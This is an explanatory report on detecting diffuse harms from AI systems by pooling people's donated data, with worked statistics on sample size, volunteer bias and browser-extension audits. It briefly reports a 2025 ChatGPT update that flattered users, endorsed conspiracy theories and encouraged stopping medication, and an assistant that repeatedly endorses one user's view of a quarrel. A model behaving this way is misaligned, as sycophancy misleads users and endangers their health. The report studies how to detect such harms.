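# Pooling people's own data to detect diffuse AI harms

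## What diffuse harms are and why single cases do not reveal them

A diffuse harm is spread over many people and is so small, rare or ambiguous in each case that only pooled data reveal it. Software that sets drivers' pay, screens applicants for credit or answers medical questions can do such harm on a large scale, because one system deals with millions of people and each of them sees only their own result. Researchers, workers' groups and ordinary users have tried to detect such harms by pooling many people's records. Some ask volunteers to install a browser extension or to send the same request at the same moment. Others collect chatbot conversations, accounts of what went wrong, or the files that companies hold on their customers.

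People tend not to recognise diffuse harms from AI systems, or not to hold anyone responsible for them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) described the same problem with other injuries in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*. They called an injury that the injured person has not recognised an "unperceived injurious experience". Their examples were people living downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom had cancer without knowing it, and shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They argued that before people can complain, they have to see that something injured them ("naming") and then hold somebody responsible ("blaming"), and that most injuries never get past these early steps.

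### Three forms

One form of diffuse harm is a small loss to many people. For example, a ride-hailing app's pay formula might give drivers 3 per cent less than it should. Traffic, distance and time of day change a driver's weekly earnings by far more than that, so a single driver can't tell whether the formula contributed to a bad week. If 100,000 drivers should each have earned $800 that week, together they have lost $2.4 million. Drivers may well suspect a problem. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) remark that FairFare, a tool that pools rideshare pay data, put numbers on a hunch that drivers already had.

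A harm can also be severe but rare. Suppose a person asks a chatbot about side effects, stops taking a prescribed medicine and ends up in hospital. They know they are ill, but they do not know how many other people received similar advice from the chatbot, or whether they would have stopped anyway, as many patients do without consulting one.

An unequal error rate between groups is the hardest form of diffuse harm to see from a single case. Every system that screens credit applications refuses some people it should have accepted. Suppose one wrongly refuses 4 per cent of creditworthy men and 8 per cent of creditworthy women. A refused woman gets the same letter as a refused man. About half of the wrongly refused women would still have been refused at the men's rate, and nothing identifies which half. The harm is the gap between the two rates, which can't be measured from one person's result.

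A related problem is harm that builds up in one person's life. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, describe a user whose assistant keeps endorsing the same account of a quarrel. Each reply is acceptable on its own, but over time the user finds it hard to consider other interpretations. Someone who read the full record of these conversations might notice the drift. This problem overlaps with diffuse harm when the drift affects only some users, because, as Li, Jiang and Liu note, an average can hide a harmed subgroup.

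### What a pooled study has to know

To turn many experiences into evidence about a system, researchers need to know whom it dealt with, what it did, what happened to those people, and what would have happened to them otherwise.

Turning a count of harms into a rate requires a denominator, the number of people or interactions exposed to the system. Suppose 40 users of a chatbot went to hospital in one year after stopping a medicine, and 4 in every 10,000 people do so in an ordinary year. Reading the 40 cases would not show whether that is too many, because that depends on the number of users. Among 100,000 users, 40 cases are what we would expect if the chatbot were harmless, but among 10,000 users they are ten times as many as we would expect.

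Drug regulators know this problem well, because they have long relied on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. In *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a review of the evidence on a class of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, Ueda (2026) notes that such reports generally don't show how many patients took the drug and give little or no idea of what would have happened without it. Expert judgement of single cases does not make up for this missing information. In one trial, investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of those five patients had received a placebo.

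The painkiller rofecoxib shows how long a serious harm can stay hidden. More than 80 million people took it between 1999 and its withdrawal in 2004, and a trial eventually found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of cardiovascular disease. Heart attacks have many causes, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a pill, especially when the disease it treated was itself a cardiovascular risk, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* pointed out. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) analysed British family doctors' records. They matched 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users. They also compared each patient's prescriptions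 just before the event with the same patient's prescriptions in earlier periods. The comparison within patients would have flagged the risk two years after launch, and the matched comparison after three.

That result benefited from hindsight, since the researchers knew which drug and which outcome to check. The two methods also gave very different estimates of the extra risk, 83 per cent and 18 per cent, which suggests that a diffuse harm is easier to notice than to measure.

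Comparing two people's results can mislead when they differ in ways that affect the decision. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses own property in common. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the issuing bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no unlawful discrimination, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The spouses who complained shared their finances but typically had different credit scores, and sometimes only one of them was on the mortgage.

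The regulator's comparison held credit history equal, so it could not detect any disadvantage to women that came through their credit histories. The regulator itself called unequal access to credit a systemic problem.

### Ways of pooling, and what each one records

Most of the methods below depend on data donation, in which people voluntarily give their own digital records to researchers or an association for a stated purpose. The methods differ in which of the four facts they capture.

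| Way of pooling | Whom the system dealt with | What it did | What happened to the person | What would have happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser-extension audit: volunteers install software that records, or changes, what a website shows them | Volunteers only | Yes | Only if volunteers also answer questions | Only if the software changes the page for some of them |
| Coordinated test: many people make the same request at the same time and compare the answers | Testers only | Yes | Rarely, as the request is a trial | Partly, from other testers' answers |
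| Donated data export: the file of personal records that a company gives a user on request | Donors only | Whatever the company logged | In part | No |
| Data cooperative: members govern an organisation that holds their pooled data, such as pay records | Members only | Yes, job by job | Yes, for earnings | Partly, from other members or earlier months |
| Shared chatbot transcripts | Donors only | Yes, word for word | Only what users typed | No |
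| Volunteered reports of harm | No | As the reporter describes it | Yes, by the reporter's account | No |

The word "only" in the left-hand columns matters a lot, since volunteers differ from everyone else and a study of a rare harm needs very many of them. Even a complete transcript can be hard to interpret. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for an email demanding an unpaid sum. The user may be running a scam, or may just find it awkward to ask an associate for money.

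### How incident catalogues differ

Pooled records are easy to confuse with AI incident databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the two best known. The AI Incident Database gathers submissions, mainly news articles, about events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that works from clusters of news articles about the same event. The founding paper of the AI Incident Database, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), set out the aim of letting a product manager look up what had gone wrong elsewhere and design against it, for which one well-documented case is enough.

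AI incident databases are not enough to find out how often a particular system harms people. They cover AI systems everywhere, and many entries concern somebody's conduct more than a system's errors. Dai and colleagues cite an entry about the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. Because the databases define an incident as a single event, harms that accumulate without one are unlikely to appear, a limitation that *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) acknowledges in its own data. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency are probably undercounted. The totals also depend on press coverage, which favours what *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) calls "large, English-speaking AI actors", and on how active contributors are. *From Incidents to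 Insights* (2025) found that a single prolific submitter often supplied many of the reports on one incident. An underpaid driver's case will not appear in these databases until somebody has pooled drivers' pay records and a newspaper has covered the result.

### Who runs the pooling

Dai and colleagues sort possible organisers by their relation to the system. A first-party administrator is the company that operates it, as OpenAI operates ChatGPT. The company knows how many people use the system, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm. It also knows the date of every update and can change the product directly. But it can define the problem too narrowly, or see the evidence and do nothing. It also can't see what happens to users after they close the window, so it may know less about that than a hospital does.

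A hospital that buys an AI tool for writing up doctors' appointments would be a second-party administrator. It can compare the tool's notes with the corrections its clinicians make. If errors cluster in, for example, visits about pregnancy complications, it can warn its staff and press the supplier for a fix. It cannot repair the model itself, and it has data only from its own patients.

Third-party administrators are outsiders such as charities, workers' groups and government bodies. They usually see little beyond what people give them and have to work through publicity or the courts. A regulator with legal authority over the company is better placed. The Apple Card inquiry drew on 400,000 applications, which the couples who complained could not have assembled themselves.

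### From algorithm audits to chatbots

Outsiders first tested algorithms systematically by adapting a social science method, the audit study, in which testers who differ in one respect, such as race, apply for the same job or flat. These outsiders sent automated queries, set up fake accounts or hired crowdworkers. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 such audits of public systems and found that 21 dealt mainly with discrimination and 29 with distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets.

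Experts planned these audits, and experts do not always know where to look. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from its image-captioning system, then learned after release that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. The paper uses the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for users detecting, understanding and questioning problematic machine behaviour during ordinary use, and it gathers 15 cases. The researchers found these cases through their own knowledge and searches of news and social media, so the collection leans towards problems that had already attracted public attention.

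In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic cropping seemed to keep white faces in image previews and cut out Black faces. One user objected that a single example could not establish a pattern, and a user's 92-trial experiment then favoured Black faces. Twitter's own study, *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), drew 10,000 random pairs of portraits for each pairing of Black and white women and men. The model leaned slightly towards white faces and much more strongly towards women, and it chose a white woman over a Black man 63.5 per cent of the time. Yee and colleagues thought contrast with the background might explain the conflicting result, since the user's trials had a plain white background and most of their own portraits had dark ones. Users had correctly suspected a racial skew but had missed the larger skew towards women.

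Anyone could repeat the cropping test, because the results were public and the same image gave the same crop. But people use general-purpose AI (models that can serve many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) mostly in private one-to-one exchanges, as Nicholas observed. Replies also vary, and they increasingly depend on what the system remembers about the user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that tests from a blank account can therefore miss the harms that people encounter in use.

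Crowds have still caught some chatbot failures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users began posting examples of it flattering them, endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues attribute this response partly to luck, because the behaviour affected nearly everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing relatives who had developed spiritual delusions while using ChatGPT, and no comparable response followed. Dai and colleagues concede that this problem was probably harder to fix, but it also reached the public as separate family stories, and there was no way to tell from them how many families were affected. Their proposal, aggregated individual reporting (AIR), is a standing mechanism that would collect people's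 reports about one AI system, analyse them together and act on the pattern.

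## How many people are needed and how volunteers distort the result

A pooled study may have too few people to reveal a harm, in which case recruiting more will help. But if volunteers differ from everyone else in ways related to the harm, recruiting more of them may only make a wrong answer look more precise.

### Finding a rare harm at all

Suppose a harm affects a fraction p of users, and researchers examine n users chosen at random. The chance that none of the n was harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to fall to 0.05, which gives

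n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a harm affects 1 user in 1,000, it takes data from about 3,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. People could easily dismiss a single case as bad luck, though, and a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least five takes about 9,200 users.

The formula also shows that many people may have been harmed even if a search finds no cases. If researchers examine 3,000 random users and find no case, they can rule out rates above roughly 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. For a chatbot with 100 million users, almost 100,000 people could still have been harmed. If the researchers examined only 300 users and found no case, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

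### Telling a raised rate from an ordinary one

Most diffuse harms have other causes too, so researchers usually have to compare two rates, for example among users before and after an update. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power, using a test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is then about

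n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent takes about 43,000 people per group. The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The same formula works for averages, such as weekly pay, if twice the squared standard deviation replaces the term in square brackets.

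| Comparison | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Wrongful credit refusals of 4% and 8% | 550 |
| Average weekly pay of $800 and $776 (standard deviation $200) | 1,100 |
| A harm affecting 1 and 2 users in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| A harm affecting 1% and 1.2% of users | 43,000 |
| Hospital admissions of 4 and 8 per 10,000 users a year | 59,000 |

A cooperative of a few thousand drivers could therefore detect a 3 per cent pay cut. Data from a few hundred creditworthy applicants of each sex would reveal a doubled refusal rate, if anyone outside the bank could tell who was creditworthy. The hospital example would need far more people than the few hundred donors that data donation commonly yields.

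These figures assume groups of equal size. If only 10 per cent of people belong to the group that may be worse off, the total has to be about 2.8 times as large. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (Borchers, 2025) simulated a test of whether a predictive model, such as one that identifies students at risk of failing, is less accurate for one group. Accuracy was measured as the probability that the model ranks a random student who fails as more at risk than a random student who passes. With 1,000 students in two equal groups, the test reached 80 per cent power only when this probability differed between the groups by at least 0.1. For a difference of 0.05, power stayed well below 80 per cent even with 2,000 students. When 90 per cent of the students were in one group, 2,000 were too few to reach 80 per cent power even for a difference of 0.1. A study of this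 size that finds no bias therefore doesn't show that the model is fair.

Researchers who test repeatedly as reports come in need stricter statistical thresholds, which increase the number of donors required. Any noise they add to protect donors' privacy increases it further.

### Many messages from few people

Chat histories make a small study look big, because one person can donate thousands of messages. But messages from the same person resemble each other. Someone who asks about medicines once will probably ask again, in similar words, and get similar answers. If each person contributes m messages and r is the correlation between messages from the same person, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor known as the design effect:

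design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent messages would carry the same information. With 100 people, 1,000 messages each and r = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the 100,000 messages carry as much information as about 1,000 independent ones. Collecting ten times as many messages from the same 100 people would add almost nothing, because the effective number can't exceed the number of people divided by r. If the 100,000 messages came from 1,000 people instead, the effective number would be about 9,200.

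*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of this effect. To measure how often participants in paid online research use ChatGPT to help with their answers, the researchers linked the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people to records of 712,930 submissions on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants. Participants had used ChatGPT for 7,100 submissions, or 1.00 per cent. If the submissions had been independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would have been about 0.97 to 1.02 per cent. The researchers allowed for clustering by repeatedly resampling people rather than individual submissions, which gave an interval of 0.72 to 1.32 per cent. About 4,200 independent submissions would have given the same precision.

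Of the 408 people, 21 accounted for 64 per cent of the assisted submissions. Leaving them out cut the rate of assisted submissions from 1.00 to 0.40 per cent, so an estimate can depend heavily on whether a few unusual people decide to donate. The result also depends on whether researchers count submissions or people. ChatGPT was involved in 1 per cent of submissions, but 68 per cent of the people had used it on at least one. A harm that occurs in 1 per cent of conversations could affect most users once or a few users many times, and these would call for different responses.

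### False positives swamp a rare harm

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so they use a classifier, often now a language model, to flag the ones that seem to show the harm. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of harmful conversations (its sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of harmless ones (its specificity). Among 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900, which adds 999 false positives. Only 90 of its 1,089 flags, about 8 per cent, are correct.

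If researchers know the classifier's error rates, they can correct the total:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With the figures above, this gives exactly 1 in 1,000. But when the harm is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the specificity were 98.9 per cent, the same number of flags would imply no harm, and if it were 99.1 per cent, the harm would be twice as common. To estimate specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, researchers would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand.

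False positives also reduce statistical power. If the harm doubled from 1 to 2 in 1,000 conversations, the share flagged would rise only from 1.09 to 1.18 per cent. Detecting that change takes about 222,000 independent conversations per group, compared with 23,500 for a perfect classifier.

One remedy is for people to read every conversation the classifier flags, which in the example means reading 1,089 instead of 100,000. This removes the false positives but does not recover the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Sehgal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to flag submissions made with ChatGPT's help in studies that expressly banned AI, and then read all the flagged submissions. They confirmed 61 of 73 but could not say how many the classifier had missed.

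Another remedy is to first discard most of the harmless records using a more reliable criterion. Sehgal and colleagues gave the classifier only the 12,564 submissions during which the person had sent ChatGPT a message. The classifier found help in 57 per cent of these, so a moderate number of false positives mattered much less than they would have in the full set. Many harms offer no such filter; for example, the timestamps in a chat log can't be used to separate bad medical advice from good.

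### When harmed people are likelier to donate

So far we have assumed that donors are a random sample. Participation bias is error caused by differences between people who contribute data and those who do not.

A chatbot might have a million users, of whom 1,000, or 0.1 per cent, have suffered a particular harm. If 5 per cent of the harmed users and 1 per cent of the others donate their data, the study receives data from 50 harmed users and 9,990 unharmed ones. The harm then appears to affect 0.5 per cent of users, five times the true rate. Doubling both donation rates with a bigger advertising campaign would bring in 20,080 donors, but the harm would still appear to affect 0.5 per cent. The bias can also go the other way, because harmed people may have deleted their accounts or be too ill or embarrassed to take part. If only 0.2 per cent of them donated, and the others still donated at 1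 per cent, the harm would appear to affect 0.02 per cent of users.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for this error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The error is the average among donors minus the average in the whole population. In the equation, f is the fraction of the population that donated, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the whole population, between donating and having the outcome. The equation is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded outcomes are correct.

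Even a very small ρ can cause a large error. In the chatbot example, f is 1 per cent, σ is 0.032 and ρ is only 0.013, yet the error is four times the rate being measured. A random sample of 63 people would typically be as accurate as these 10,040 volunteers.

The equation also explains why recruiting more volunteers may not help. A larger f shrinks the middle term, but if harmed people remain five times as likely to donate, doubling both donation rates also raises ρ from 0.013 to 0.018, and the two changes cancel out. The error falls only if the extra recruits are less connected to the harm, or if nearly everyone takes part. Random selection, by contrast, keeps ρ close to zero, with a typical size of 1/√N in a population of N people.

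Meng's example was the 2016 US presidential election. In a large pre-election survey, the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. Meng calculated that, at that level, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The usual confidence interval does not account for this correlation, so it keeps shrinking around the wrong value as the sample grows.

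Meng could calculate ρ because the true election result was known. There is no comparable count of the people a chatbot has harmed, and the donors' own data give almost no information about ρ because they cover only people who took part. Researchers therefore have to take a value of ρ from similar studies or try a range of values.

#### Do trends escape the problem?

Some researchers think this standard is too strict. *Big data, big problems* (2021) criticized Meng and defended a very large COVID-19 survey that recruited people through Facebook. It argued that the survey was meant to catch sudden changes, for which ρ is a poor guide to quality. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) partly supports this view. The Facebook survey's estimate of the US vaccination rate was more biased than a small random survey's, but the paper concluded that such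 data can still help reveal relative patterns.

In the chatbot example, the defence works if people's donating habits stay the same. If the harm then doubles to 0.2 per cent, the apparent rate also doubles, from 0.5 to 1 per cent, so the study shows the trend correctly even though both levels are wrong. But the apparent rate would rise just as much if the harm stayed at 0.1 per cent and a newspaper story persuaded 10 per cent of harmed users to donate instead of 5 per cent. Volunteers' data can track a trend only while the link between harm and donation stays stable, and publicity about a harm is quite likely to change that link.

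### Who donates, and who drops out

Most evidence on donation rates comes from studies that asked people for a data export. In *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024) asked Facebook users for two files. In *Can We Get Rid of Bias?*, Hase and Haim (2024) let German students and members of an online panel choose among four social media platforms. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* describes a German study that paid 5 euros for a first donation and 3 euros for each further one. Sehgal and colleagues give figures for ChatGPT histories, as does Voncken (2025) in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

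| Study | People asked | Said they were willing | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keusch and colleagues | 913 Facebook users | 79% | 38% |
| Hase and Haim, students | 345 | 63% | 20% |
| Hase and Haim, online panel | 2,039 | 52% | 12% |
| *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms* | 2,318 social media users | – | 13% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 2,884 weekly ChatGPT users | – | 27% |
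| Voncken | 93 people who began a survey | 55% opened the donation page | 26% |

The highest rate came from an unusually cooperative group. All the Facebook users had already let researchers install tracking software on a device, and the 913 included only those who had agreed to an extra task before learning what it was. *Can't get enough data?* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual maximum rate for donation requests at the end of a survey at about 25 per cent.

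Many people who agree to donate never manage it. They have to request the file, wait for it, find it, unpack it and upload it. Of the 41 people who told Keusch and colleagues why they had not donated after agreeing to, 83 per cent mentioned a technical problem. Those who refused outright more often mentioned privacy (24 per cent) or fear of misuse (20 per cent). Asking people in advance whether they would donate is therefore a poor way to plan a study. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* found a correlation of only 0.28 between people's answers about hypothetical donations and their responses to a real request nine months later.

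Hase and Haim tested whether help or encouragement would raise the donation rate. Personal technical support did not raise it. Among students, 24 per cent donated without support, compared with 19 per cent of those who had help requesting their data and 16 per cent of those who had help uploading it. The support was compulsory, so it may have felt like an extra chore, and the student sample was smaller than planned. Offering people an analysis of their own media use made no clear difference, and neither did a video about the value of donations to society. None of these measures made the donors more typical either.

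Volunteers distort an estimate of harm when the traits that lead people to donate are also connected with being harmed. In Hase and Haim's samples, donors did not differ consistently from others in age, sex or education, but they had better technical skills and leaned further left. In the larger sample, they also used social media more. Heavy users have more chances to be harmed, which would push an estimate up. Skilled users may be better at spotting bad output, which could push it down. Keusch and colleagues found that people who trusted researchers were more likely to donate, as were people who distrusted Facebook, so a study of harms caused by a disliked company may attract that company's critics. Some of Hase and Haim's students declined because they never used social media for news and thought their data unimportant. Similarly, people whose chatbot has never given them trouble might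 see no point in donating to a study of chatbot harms.

The most direct evidence concerns Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with invented personalities. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 people donated their chat histories. People with lower well-being were more likely to donate, as were single people and those who disclosed more about themselves to the chatbot. Estimating how many companion users are unhappy from the donated chats alone would therefore give too high a figure.

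Donors can also leave things out. In the German study of four platforms, participants could delete entries before uploading, and 13 per cent of first-round donors did so. They mainly removed comments, searches and the names of accounts they followed. Nobody deleted anything from their TikTok viewing history, which consists of timestamps and links. A chat history consists almost entirely of the kind of material those donors removed, text they had typed themselves, and the conversations people most want to delete may well be the ones that went badly. Harms that build up slowly are also harder to study because donors drop out. When the researchers came back about six months later, 68 per cent of the original donors did not donate again.

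Many people are never invited to take part. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 audits of online platforms and found a strong bias towards Western countries, especially the US, and towards material in English. Researchers cannot use statistical adjustment to learn about harms in a language that nobody in their sample speaks.

### Recruiting from a random sample

Researchers can reduce participation bias by inviting members of a probability panel, a standing group originally selected at random. Panel members can still refuse, but they have usually answered earlier surveys, so researchers know something about those who refuse. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Ernesto de León about such a study in the Netherlands. The project invited about 4,600 people, and 500 donated. The donors were older and better educated,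 had better digital skills and trusted science more. They were also less left-leaning, the reverse of Hase and Haim's German donors, so a correction that suits one study may be wrong for another.

De León also compared how people's traits related to their use of news, social media and search engines. These relationships were often similar among donors and in the full sample, though some changed direction. This is encouraging for research on who uses what, but less so for counting harmed people, because a count can be badly wrong even when the relationships between other variables are right.

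Researchers without a panel can learn about non-donors by giving everyone they invite a short questionnaire, as *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends. If the questionnaire asks about the harm, they can see whether people who report it donate more often than others. This measures the bias directly, at least among people who answer the questionnaire.

### What weighting can repair

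Weighting gives more influence to donors from groups that are underrepresented among the donors. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 30, and the harm affects 0.15 per cent of them and 0.05 per cent of older users, or 0.1 per cent overall. If younger users are four times as likely to donate, they make up 80 per cent of the donors, and the unweighted rate is 0.13 per cent. Counting each age group as half of the total gives the correct rate of 0.1 per cent. However, weighting makes the estimate less precise. With 10,000 donors, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a random sample of 6,400 users.

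This works because, in the example, harmed and unharmed people of the same age are equally likely to donate. If harmed people in both age groups were five times as likely to donate, the weighted estimate would be 0.5 per cent. Weighting by age can't remove a bias that comes from the harm itself, and researchers who know only the donors' ages can't tell which situation they are in. A similar problem occurred in a poll on the 2024 US presidential election. The pollsters had used sample matching, which selects respondents who resemble a target sample, but *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applied Meng's method to the poll and found that non-response bias remained.

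More elaborate models are meant to correct for unmeasured differences. *The Rise of AI Companions* used a Heckman selection model, which estimates people's chance of donating together with the outcome under study. The model is most convincing when some factor affects whether people donate but does not directly affect the outcome. Relationship status and self-disclosure predicted donation in this study but could plausibly affect well-being too, so the correction is hard to verify.

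A safer way to use volunteers is to combine them with a small random sample. *Bayesian predictive inference when integrating a non-probability sample and a probability sample* (2023) does this, using the volunteers to supplement the random sample. Meng likewise argued for giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than their size suggests. In a study of chatbot harms, a few thousand randomly chosen users could provide a rough estimate of the overall rate of harm, and volunteers could provide enough cases to show what the harm looks like and which kinds of conversation lead to it.

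### Checking logs against surveys

Surveys reach people who would never share their chat history, which makes them a possible check on donated logs. Results so far suggest that survey answers and logs can differ a great deal, for reasons that are hard to separate.

Voncken compared 24 survey respondents with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The amount of use looked similar, with about the same number of sessions per day and minutes per session, although the survey group reported roughly 2.5 more sessions a week. The type of use differed. Survey respondents were 54 percentage points more likely to have a short paragraph as their typical prompt, while single short sentences were 42 points more common in the logs. The median respondent named two kinds of task, while the median log contained four, and the logs had far more coding and translation.

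People may well forget quick one-line questions. But to protect privacy, Voncken did not link survey answers to logs, so the two groups may also have contained different kinds of people. The classifier that sorted the logged prompts into tasks also added errors. With 24 people in each group, the power formula gives 80 per cent power only for differences of nearly 40 percentage points or more, so the apparent agreement on the amount of use is weak evidence too.

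Sehgal and colleagues found an even larger gap between self-reports and logs. When they asked 504 people on Prolific directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, 11 per cent said yes. To spare people embarrassment, they showed almost 2,000 others lists of statements and asked only how many were true. Comparing answers for lists with and without the sensitive statement gave an estimate of 14 per cent. In the donated logs, the figure was 68 per cent.

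The log donors all used ChatGPT at least weekly, as did about 63 per cent of the survey group. Even if everyone who admitted using AI was a weekly user, the rate among weekly users would be only about 22 per cent. The rest of the gap could arise because people forgot, were reluctant to admit it despite the list method, or had different ideas of what counts as help. Donors may also have been more active on Prolific, and the classifier had about 31 chances per donor to flag something wrongly, with a single flag enough to count. A questionnaire about chatbot harms could miss just as much, especially if people did not recognise the harm when it happened.

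### Stating bounds

When researchers can't remove the bias, they can report the range of rates consistent with their data. In the chatbot example, 50 of the 10,040 donors had been harmed, and the researchers know nothing about the other 989,960 users. Without further assumptions, they can conclude only that the true rate is between 0.005 per cent (if none of those other users was harmed) and 99 per cent (if all of them were).

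An assumption about who donates narrows the range. Suppose researchers are confident that harmed people are between one-fifth and five times as likely to donate as others. An apparent rate of 0.5 per cent then means a true rate between 0.1 and 2.4 per cent. This range is still wide, but readers can see the assumption behind it and substitute their own. A questionnaire for non-donors could narrow the range further.

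The lower limit requires the fewest assumptions. It holds however unusual the volunteers were, as long as the 50 cases are real and the total number of users is known. It can't show that the chatbot caused the harm, or that the rate is higher than it would be without the chatbot. But if the harm is severe and the conversations clearly show the chatbot's role in it, 50 confirmed cases may be reason enough to act before anyone knows the true rate.

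## Browser extensions that record what platforms show people

Even with a well-chosen sample, researchers need to know what the system showed each person. People remember their feeds and search results poorly, and nobody else can look up a personalised page afterwards. A browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser, can save a copy of the page while it is on their screen. Researchers have used this method to study political ads, video recommendations and, more recently, AI-written summaries in search results.

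### How an extension collects data

Volunteers first have to give the extension access to the sites it records. Ad Observer, from New York University (NYU), collects the ads people see on Facebook and YouTube. Before users install it, Chrome warns them that it can "read and change your data" on both sites. NYU promises in its installation guide that the extension changes nothing and collects only ads, but the permission allows far more, so volunteers have to trust the researchers.

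GESIS Surf, an extension from a German research institute, is a typical recent design. Ramirez, Mangold and Stier (2026) report in *GESIS Surf* that more than 1,000 members of a survey panel have used it. On each page a participant opens, the extension runs a script that records clicks, scrolling and the page's title. It also copies the HTML, the code the browser uses to draw the page. If researchers saved only the address and downloaded the page later, they would get a version that wasn't personalised for that participant.

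The extension filters the data before anything leaves the participant's computer. For sites the researchers have listed as sensitive, such as webmail, it sends the site's name but no title or copy of the page. For some of these, such as pornography sites, it withholds the name too. Participants can also pause recording for 15 minutes. But the extension records unlisted sites in full, so it would capture a small clinic's patient portal unless the researchers had listed it or the participant had paused recording.

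When the participant leaves a site, the extension sends the record over an encrypted connection to the researchers' database. Participants log in with personal accounts, so the researchers can link what each person saw to their survey answers.

### What an extension misses

Phones are the biggest gap in what browser extensions can record. Chrome's mobile version does not support extensions, as *Impact of Extensions on Browser Performance* (2024) notes, and a browser extension can't see inside a separate app anyway. Who Targets Me, a group whose extension records political ads, tells visitors on phones to use a laptop instead. This affects who can take part. In 2019, 23 per cent of Black and 25 per cent of Hispanic households in the US relied on smartphones for internet access, compared with 12 per cent of white households. These figures come from *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021),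 in which the US news organisation The Markup describes its own monitoring project.

An extension also records only what the company's server sends to the browser. It can't record which posts a ranking system considered and left out, or why the system chose the others. If a lender's website shows applicants a rejection but not the score behind it, collecting copies of that page from a thousand volunteers won't reveal the score.

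Extensions can miss even visible material when a site changes its layout. The Markup warned that its software might not work equally well on all the versions of the site that Facebook was testing on users.

### Political ads and news feeds

Ad Observer supplied data to the NYU Ad Observatory, a public website about political advertising. The site combined ads from volunteers' browsers with the libraries of political ads that Facebook and Google already published. The libraries were useful for totals, such as the site's report before the 2020 US election that Donald Trump had spent twice as much as Joe Biden on ads across their Facebook pages since July. The volunteers' data added information about whom advertisers were trying to reach. The description of NYU's *Ad Observer* gives examples such as Trump ads aimed at fans of Audi and job ads that excluded women.

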